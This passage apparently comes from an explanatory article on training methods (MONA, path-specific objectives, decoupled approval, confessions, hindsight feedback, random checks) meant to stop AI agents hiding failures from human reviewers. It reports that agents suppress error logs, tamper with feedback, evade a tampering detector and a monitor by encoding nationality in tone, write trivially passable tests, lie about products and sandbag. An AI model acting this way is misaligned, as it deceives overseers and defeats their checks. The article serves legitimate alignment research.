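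Nor are language models robustly optimal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here R_π is the model's score, R_random is the score from random choices, and R_capable is the best score possible with the model's abilities, as estimated from separate subtasks. In one task, models had to build the tallest tower possible from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Many estimated heights well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was only one step. Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. The models date from early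 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

This measure could also help with hidden logs. With the lenient human, an agent that always shows the log gets 0.8, one that shows or hides it at random gets 0.9, and one that hides only failures gets 1. With approval as the goal, the agent that always shows the log scores (0.8 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Such a score means the agent is passing up approvals, provided it is able to hide a log, which the developer can check by asking it to hide one.

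A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with bad goals might act well, or deliberately fail a safety evaluation, if this served those goals. An approval-seeking agent that recognised the test could show the log every time and so look like an agent that never hides anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, reasoned about how they would be graded. Comparing an agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary work may expose the difference, but only if the developer has an independent record of which installations failed.

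Arghal and colleagues therefore also look inside the model. They train *probes*, small networks that predict facts about the task from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such a probe can help distinguish a model that has misjudged where the goal is from one that is heading somewhere else. For a hidden log, a similar probe would test whether the agent was predicting the reviewer's decision when it suppressed the error. Researchers know the true position of everything in a grid and can train the probe on it, but reliable labels for what an agent expects a reviewer to do are much harder to get.

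## Can training remove the gain from controlling the human's observations?

An agent gains from hiding a failed installation because its choice changes the log, the log changes the human's decision, and her decision determines the agent's reward. A developer can compute the reward so that it ignores one of these effects. The agent can still hide the log, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

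The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a simple case, because its posts can still change a user's opinions but doing so no longer raises the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone, so that the influence of earlier posts stays out of the predictions. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find posts the user would like and posts whose clicks the model overestimates.

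### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of redesign into a general method. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few developers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should produce, so it is better if the recommender has no reason to influence them at all. A *path-specific objective* therefore counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate variables. The method has five steps:

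1. Draw the causal influence diagram and mark the delicate variables **Z**.
2. Delete the arrows through which the agent's action affects **Z**, both directly and by way of the rest of the environment.
3. Choose a *natural distribution* for **Z**, meaning the values it would take without the agent's influence. These must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly.
4. Simulate each action with those values in place of the real **Z**, and compute the reward.
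5. Train the agent to maximise that reward.

Up to a constant, the agent then maximises the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

where a is the action, ā is a default action, and π is the policy that the agent will follow afterwards. This is the utility of doing a if the delicate variables behaved as they would have under ā. The altered diagram has no path from the action to **Z**, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on **Z**. It isn't trying to keep **Z** constant either, and may still change it as a side effect.

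Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the natural distribution. The most principled is a *policy baseline*, which simulates what would happen to **Z** if a trusted policy were in control. If that is too hard to simulate, designers can use a *state baseline*, a rule for how **Z** usually changes. The simplest option is to hold **Z** fixed at its current value, and they interpret the recommender with a frozen model of the user's preferences this way.

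Over several time steps, experiments alone generally can't measure a path-specific effect, because the reward has to reflect the agent's action in one part of the world and the default action in another. A simulator can compute the effect. Without one, the developer has to approximate it.

### A blocked path and a drifting audience

In the first of two experiments, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short route.

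The delicate variable is the person's position. With that position held fixed, the short way gives the agent no reward while someone stands on it, so the path-specific agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, earning an average reward of 1.43. Whether that is acceptable depends on the case. Some developers would worry about an agent that never hides a log on purpose but takes advantage of every log that goes missing.

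The second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click come back more often. Neural networks learn to predict the users' interests, and every ten steps the networks with the best scores replace those with the worst. This selection favours networks that make their audience more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues computed the scores as though preferences had followed a natural distribution, but let the networks build up loyalty as before.

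All three natural distributions slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift didn't stop, because users came to like what they saw. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more by repeatedly showing users the same topics.

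The method is therefore safe only if **Z** is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider this hard to prove. Logs may not be stable, because an agent that runs commands in quiet mode to keep its output short will leave the log of a failure blank, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

### Computing the reward as though the log had been shown

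In the installation example, the developer can compute the reward from the decision the human would have made if the agent had shown the log. The agent then gets a reward of 1 if the installation works and 0 if it is broken, whether or not the agent shows the log. At p = 0.8, all four of the agent's policies get an average reward of 0.8, so it gains nothing by hiding the log.

Removing the incentive to hide logs doesn't give the agent a reason to show them. It is indifferent, so its earlier habits and any small penalties determine what it does. If producing a readable log lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, its best policy is to hide every log. The lenient human then gets 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same as when the agent hid logs to win her approval.

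Indifference is the aim for political beliefs, because nobody wants the recommender to push them in any direction. But the developer wants the reviewer to see the log, so she could ask for more than the indifference she would get from a method designed for variables without a good reward.

She also has to be careful about which arrows she cuts. Suppose the agent first chooses how to do the installation. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time but lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, while careless work succeeds 50% of the time and doesn't lower it. The human is lenient throughout.

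| Log used to compute the human's decision | Agent's reward for careful work | Agent's reward for careless work |
|---|---|---|
| The real log, with failures hidden | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The actual installation's log, as though shown | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The log that a careful agent would have produced and shown | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The log as it was before the installation, blank | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only the second row rewards careful work. There, the developer deletes only the arrow from the show-or-hide choice and keeps the arrow from the installation to its log. The third row, a policy baseline, and the fourth, a fixed state, both cut every route from the agent to the log, as steps 2 and 3 require. That includes the route through the quality of the agent's work, which the developer wants to reward.

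To compute that row, she needs a copy of the log that the agent can't alter. If she has one, she could just give it to the reviewer. The path-specific reward is more useful when such copies exist only during training, for instance because the installations are simulated.

### The war game and the betting game

Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on games in which one player can deceive another. In the war game, player T decides whether to attack player S. S earns 2.9 by always defending and 2.8 by following the honest policy of retreating when weak.

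Path-specific training removes the arrow from S's move to T's decision. S's move then affects only the 1 point it gets for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The honest policy always earns this point, while a policy of always defending earns it only the 90% of the time that S is strong, so S learns to be honest. The choice of natural distribution makes no difference, because T's decision adds the same amount to S's reward whatever S does. When the trained agent plays the real game, T attacks it whenever it retreats. Compared with always defending, honesty lowers S's expected payoff by 0.1 and raises T's from 0.9 to 1.

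S is honest only because it happens to prefer the action that reveals its weakness. If it got the extra point for defending whether it was strong or weak, path-specific training would teach it to defend every time. S would no longer be defending to influence T, but T would still mistake a weak S for a strong one.

The betting game removes this lucky preference. T bets on a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and sees only S's report of it. S gains when T bets correctly, except that 10% of the time it can gain more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Without a safeguard, S learns to report the next number up in those 10% of cases and the true number otherwise. T still does best by following the reports.

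Here S can earn reward only by influencing T. Once training cuts that path, every policy earns the same, so S learns neither to teach T nor to deceive it. This leaves both S and T worse off. The deceptive S gives T the right number 90% of the time, but an S that reports at random is right only a third of the time.

### Shielding

Sahbane and colleagues' alternative is *shielding*, which leaves the reward unchanged and checks policies before the agent adopts them. Training starts from a reference policy that the developer knows is safe. The algorithm computes a policy with a higher reward and tests it for deception in every possible setting, using the definition based on intention and false belief. If the policy passes, it becomes the new reference; otherwise, the algorithm discards it. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, including the one that path-specific training missed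 in the betting game.

In the installation example with the lenient human, suppose the reference policy is to show every log. Hiding the failures would raise the agent's reward from 0.8 to 1, but the shield rejects it because the agent would be doing it to get broken installations approved. The agent falls back on the reference policy and keeps showing every log, so unlike the path-specific agent, it informs the human.

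The shield can miss deception if the reference policy is unsafe, because the test for intention also uses that policy as its comparison. The test finds no intention when the only alternative to hiding failures is hiding every log. So if the developer starts with an agent that hides every log, thinking this harmless because the agent treats successes and failures alike, the shield will let it switch to hiding only the failures.

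The shield also passes the agent that is rewarded for a clean log and so hides failures, because that agent doesn't intend to get the human's approval. A developer who wants to stop such an agent needs a shield that checks what the human sees rather than one that checks for deception.

Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The two games are small enough to solve by hand, each lasts one step, and T's policy is fixed. The shield checks every setting, which might be infeasible in a realistic problem. They also don't know whether the search would reliably find good safe policies in such a problem.

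### Asking about a different action

An agent might also interfere with the feedback itself, for example by changing a rating after the evaluator gives it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the evaluator judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the evaluator about the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the rating.

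Suppose the agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half. The evaluator rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 to the rating that arrives at that step.

| | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator judges the action taken | 1 | 5 |
| Evaluator judges a separate query | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With separate queries, tampering inflates both ratings by 2.5 on average, so working keeps its lead of 1. The general proof is equally short. If tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the query k, its average effect on the training update in situation s is

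$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The expectation splits into two factors because the agent draws the action and the query independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always sum to one. The path from an action to the recorded rating is still there, but the rating no longer counts for or against that action.

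Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is a score represented by the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
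|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

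The better of the two decoupled agents disturbs the blocks at the same rate as an agent with nothing to gain from it (last row). The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent wasn't trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

These results depend on an almost ideal evaluator. The approval ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human evaluator would also have to judge actions whose results she never sees. Uesato and colleagues ran only two random seeds for most methods.

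The assumption that tampering affects all queries equally can fail for reports. Suppose the query is a report that claims a full review of files the agent never opened. The evaluator has to read it to rate it, and if it misleads her, she gives a high rating to that report and not to an honest one. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that such actions violate the assumption. The report can still mislead the evaluator who is rating it, even though decoupling protects her rating from what the agent does elsewhere.

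### Rewarding one step at a time

Most of the improvement in that table came before decoupling. The agents trained on approval considered only the rating for the current step, so they had no reason to seek out chances to tamper later. They still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this kind of short-sightedness. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. A MONA agent maximises only

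$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a_i in state s_i, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look worthwhile to the overseer.

In the causal influence diagram, this removes the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later states and rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step she is judging.

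Suppose the agent sets up logging in one step and installs the software in the next, with a lenient reviewer at the end. Ordinary training credits the first step with the later approval, which is 1 if failures leave no error message and 0.8 if they do. The agent therefore learns to suppress errors. Under MONA, the reward for the first step is only the overseer's rating of the logging setup. If she understands the command and objects to it, the agent learns to leave errors visible. If she doesn't understand it, she may rate both setups equally, leaving the agent indifferent between them. But if the agent suppresses the errors and installs the software in a single step, the reviewer's approval rewards both actions, and MONA doesn't help.

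One of three experiments comparing the methods uses a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one box in and stopped, but when the researchers let it plan over more steps, it also blocked the camera. When they made the overseer's estimates noisier, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, though over some range of planning lengths it still succeeded without cheating.

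The other two experiments trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got credit for writing correct tests but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones.

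The last experiment is the closest to hiding information from an overseer. The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, and the monitor rarely penalised these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

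### When results leak back into approval

MONA depends on keeping the actual results of an action out of the overseer's estimate. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing approval by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy's loan decision was correct. The model went back to encoding nationality, because doing so led the frozen copy to better decisions. This reopened the path from the summary to the later reward, even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time.

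A better-informed overseer can have the same effect. If a prediction market estimated how well each summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up the summaries that contained it. The overseer would then reward those summaries without knowing about the trick.

Because MONA shuts out results, an agent trained with it is also unlikely to learn good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts took for a mistake until they saw how the game went. For this reason, in January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. Their view of the potential for harm may need revisiting, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later.

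None of this determines what a trained model will do. MONA removes a reward for multi-step plans, but a model could have learned such plans elsewhere in its training.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

A leading developer now says it makes one cut of this kind. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader that sets the reward also reads the reasoning, the model can score higher by writing reasoning that looks good.

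OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a frontier training run. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent models from evading monitoring of that reasoning. In the causal influence diagram, this removes the arrow from the reasoning to the grader. The reasoning still affects the reward through the model's later actions, as it is meant to.

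As with the log, training that removes a model's gain from disguising its reasoning does not give it an incentive to make that reasoning plain. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model received *more* reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suggest that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, so it rarely mentioned nationality and had little chance to learn that doing so was rewarded. Removing a penalty for openness may likewise leave a model no more open than before.

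A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Keeping the grader from seeing the reasoning doesn't guarantee the first kind of model, so a developer has to check whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring this during training and again before deployment.

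## Can the feedback be improved so that informing the human pays?

Path-specific training at best leaves an agent indifferent to what the human sees. To give the agent an incentive to inform her, the developer can let her judgement keep influencing the reward, but change what she knows when she judges or how the training process interprets her judgement.

### Allowing for what the evaluator can't see

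Standard RLHF treats an evaluator's choices as though she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues ask what a learner could recover if it knew what she sees and what she believes when she sees it. Her choices depend only on the return she expects, **B** · G, so two return functions that lead to the same expectations produce the same feedback, however many comparisons she makes. If her true return function is G, another return function G̃ fits her feedback exactly when

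$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \quad \text{with } \mathbf{B} \cdot G' = 0$$

where c is a constant. G′ must itself be a possible return function, meaning a sum of rewards for the individual states that an attempt passes through. The set of all such G′ is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

In the NumPy example, a quiet success and stopping after Python leave the same log, but the learner can resolve this ambiguity by using other attempts whose logs the evaluator can't misread. It compares doing nothing with trying to install NumPy without Python, which gives an error, and finds that a visible failure lowers the return by 1. It adds this 1 to the return of a visible failure after Python to get the return of stopping after Python, which we can set to 0. If the evaluator thinks a quiet success is 90% likely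 when the log doesn't mention NumPy, she values that log at 4.5. The learner solves 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and correctly concludes that a quiet success is worth 5.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and its true return is 11 either way. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely when she sees the message, her feedback determines only that their average return is 11. Values of 10 for a success with normal logging and 12 for one with errors suppressed fit that feedback just as well as the true values. At a success rate of 0.5, they give normal logging an expected return of 3 and suppression 3.5, whereas the true expected returns are 3.5 for normal logging and 3 for suppression.

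The corrected method failed in only one of Lang and colleagues' four test settings, the CUDA task with a success rate of 0.5, where it still suppressed errors. In both NumPy settings, it chose default logging. In the CUDA task with a success rate of 0.1, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the ambiguity also allowed a worse answer. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF.

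Even where the method works, it doesn't make the evaluator better informed. In the NumPy task, the distrustful evaluator underestimates the corrected agent's return by 2.25 on average. Her low estimates don't count against the agent because the learner allows for her distrust. The agent keeps its logs short because she dislikes long ones, so it informs her only as far as her own reward function favours doing so.

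The learner also has to know her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake about them does limited damage if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is off by at most a small amount ρ, then

$$\lVert \tilde{G} - G \rVert \le \rho \, \lVert G \rVert \, Q$$

where Q depends on the belief matrix and is large when some part of the return has little effect on her choices. In the NumPy task, if the learner assumes that she trusts a blank log 80% of the time when the truth is 90%, it values a quiet success at 4.5/0.8 ≈ 5.6 and still chooses default logging. If it assumes 20% when the truth is 10%, it values a quiet success at only 2.5 and switches to verbose logging. The mistake is the same size, but her feedback contains much less information about quiet successes in the second case.

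For real tasks, nobody has such a matrix. Beliefs differ between evaluators, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. To rely less on such a model, they also suggest combining many quick judgements based on partial observations with a few laborious ones based on full observations.

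### Opening some of the hidden logs

The same idea can deter hiding in the installation example. Suppose the reviewer opens each hidden log with probability q, and the agent loses c whenever she discovers a failure. If the agent shows a failure, it gets 0. If it hides the failure, it expects

$$(1 - q) \times 1 + q \times (-c) = 1 - q - qc$$

so hiding stops paying once q reaches 1/(1 + c). This assumes that the reviewer approves a blank log she hasn't checked, that she rejects a failure she discovers, and that the agent can't influence the check.

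More checking is needed to deter hiding when the agent is rewarded for a clean log. The agent keeps its reward of 1 even when the reviewer rejects the installation, so hiding is worth 1 − qc, which falls to zero only when q reaches 1/c.

| Penalty c | Checks needed if the agent seeks approval | Checks needed if it seeks a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
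| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% |

Checks help little if they are even slightly too rare to stop the agent from hiding failures. With the approval-seeking agent, a penalty of 4 and the example's usual numbers, a reviewer who checks 19% of hidden logs gets about 0.48 on average, because the agent still hides every failure. If she checks 21%, the agent shows its failures and she gets 0.8, before subtracting anything for the checks themselves.

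A large penalty with very little checking, as in the bottom row, may not teach the agent to stop hiding failures, because an agent in training learns from the rewards and penalties it receives, not from the formula. Suppose the penalty is 99 and the reviewer checks 2% of hidden logs. Hiding a failure is then worth −1 on average. But if the agent hides 50 failures during training, there is a 36% chance that she checks none of them and training rewards hiding every time.

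The assumption about influence matters most for capable agents. If an agent can falsify the record so that a check misses the failure with probability m, the required checking rate rises to 1/((1 + c)(1 − m)). With a penalty of 4, the reviewer has to check 40% of hidden logs if half the checks miss the failure, and no rate is enough if more than 80% do. An agent that can predict which logs the reviewer will open can hide failures in the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tested ways of falsifying records, so developers can't take this assumption for granted.

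### Waiting for the consequences

An evaluator who can't inspect the installation may still find out later whether the software runs. *RLHS*, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes collecting feedback at that point. The method simulates the consequences instead of making people live through them.

They argue that ordinary feedback on advice is a prediction, and that the adviser can influence the prediction. Let z^H be the user's state of mind after talking to an AI system, and let EU(s, z^H) be how well things will go for her if the world is in state s. Feedback given at once reflects the first of these quantities, and feedback given in hindsight reflects the second:

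$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big]$$

In the first, s comes from her beliefs b, which the conversation has shaped. In the second, s comes from a simulator whose information z^W excludes the conversation. The system's advice still affects the outcome through what she does, but an exaggerated claim no longer makes the outcome look better than it was.

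In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer has to ask the chatbot about them, and wants the cheapest product with one particular feature. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price she paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during training.

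Training a version of Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback raised its satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Using the small chatbot's own model as the simulator gave a utility of 0.12, so even a fairly inaccurate simulator was useful.

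Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and returns counted as regret.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
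| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Ordinary feedback fails here because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome (first row). The study used only ten shopping scenarios and prewritten chatbot replies, but the differences in the other rows are large.

Hindsight doesn't show a person what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and it had the racks, so she had no sign that the cheaper one had them too, although her utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Similarly, an installation agent could report that a tedious job is impossible. If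 the reviewer believes it and gives up, she never learns that the software would have worked.

Liang and colleagues also tried what they call oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator gets all the information about the products. The evaluator would then learn of the cheaper dishwasher, but in many real tasks nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by up to

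$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An agent can still gain by hiding a fault that appears only after the simulation ends.

Hindsight feedback includes, by design, the results that MONA excludes from the overseer's approval. An evaluator who looked mainly at the outcome would reward a chatbot that frightened customers into buying the right television.

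### Rewarding an admission separately

An agent usually has something to lose by admitting a failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this disincentive. After a model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

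OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As described, this is a share of all responses, not of violations, so a model that broke instructions in 20% of its responses would have left more than a fifth of its violations unconfessed. Most of the unconfessed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

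A second experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. This fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

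*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a judge that rewards cheating in the answer might still reward honesty in the confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the trick is easy for the model to point out and for the judge to confirm. If the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

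The installation example shows what the separate reward leaves unchanged. Suppose the installation is broken, the reviewer is lenient, and the judge accepts 90% of true reports and 50% of false ones. An accepted report and the reviewer's approval are each worth 1.

| What the agent does | Reward if she decides before the report | Reward if she reads the report first |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the failure and reports it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
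| Hides the failure and admits it | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Hides the failure and denies it | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first column, the agent does best by hiding the failure from the reviewer and then admitting it to the judge. As OpenAI acknowledges, confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In the second column, an admission leads the reviewer to reject the installation, so the agent does better to deny the failure. A developer who wants honest reports therefore has to keep them from affecting approval during training. People can still read the finished model's reports, but they are then relying on a habit the model learned when admissions didn't affect approval.

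A later training run gave mixed results. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a particular objective, instead of only expressing uncertainty. But its confessions appeared to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as missed, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it did so to stay below the threshold.

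These results don't establish how much of the improvement is due to honesty. If most missed violations come from confusion, training may mainly teach the model to check its work more thoroughly. That would help an agent that had overlooked a skipped file, but it wouldn't show that training can make a deceptive agent confess. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

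### Where the agent can still hide things

| Design | What it requires of the people or judges giving feedback | What the agent may still gain by hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the evaluator's view | Choices that fit the Boltzmann formula, and beliefs that the developer knows | Differences that her feedback can't reveal, such as suppressed errors behind a success message |
| Random checks | Checking often enough, and recognising failures | Failures that the checks would miss |
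| Hindsight feedback | Judging the outcome and not the sales pitch | Better options that nobody tried, and harm that appears later |
| Separately rewarded confessions | Accepting true admissions more often than false denials | The original failure, and anything the confession doesn't cover |

Modelling the evaluator's view is hardest for the developer, because she has to know what other people believe. Hindsight feedback is easier, but it works only where the consequences appear soon enough or a simulator can predict them. Random checks don't require knowledge of people's beliefs or early or predictable consequences, but they work only if full inspection is possible.

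Checks also work well with confessions. An unchecked denial is hard to judge, because confirming that nothing went wrong can take as much work as reviewing the original task. Suppose true admissions and unchecked denials earn full credit, and denials that a check disproves earn nothing. Denying a failure is then worth 1 − q and admitting it is worth 1, so the agent does better to admit it at any rate of checking above zero. If the reviewer reads the confession before she decides, admitting the failure loses the agent her approval, and a denial is worth 2(1 − q) − qc. The rate of checking then has to reach 1/(2 + c), or about 17% with a penalty of 4. This is only slightly below the 20% needed without confessions, so most of the reduction in checking depends on keeping confessions separate from approval.
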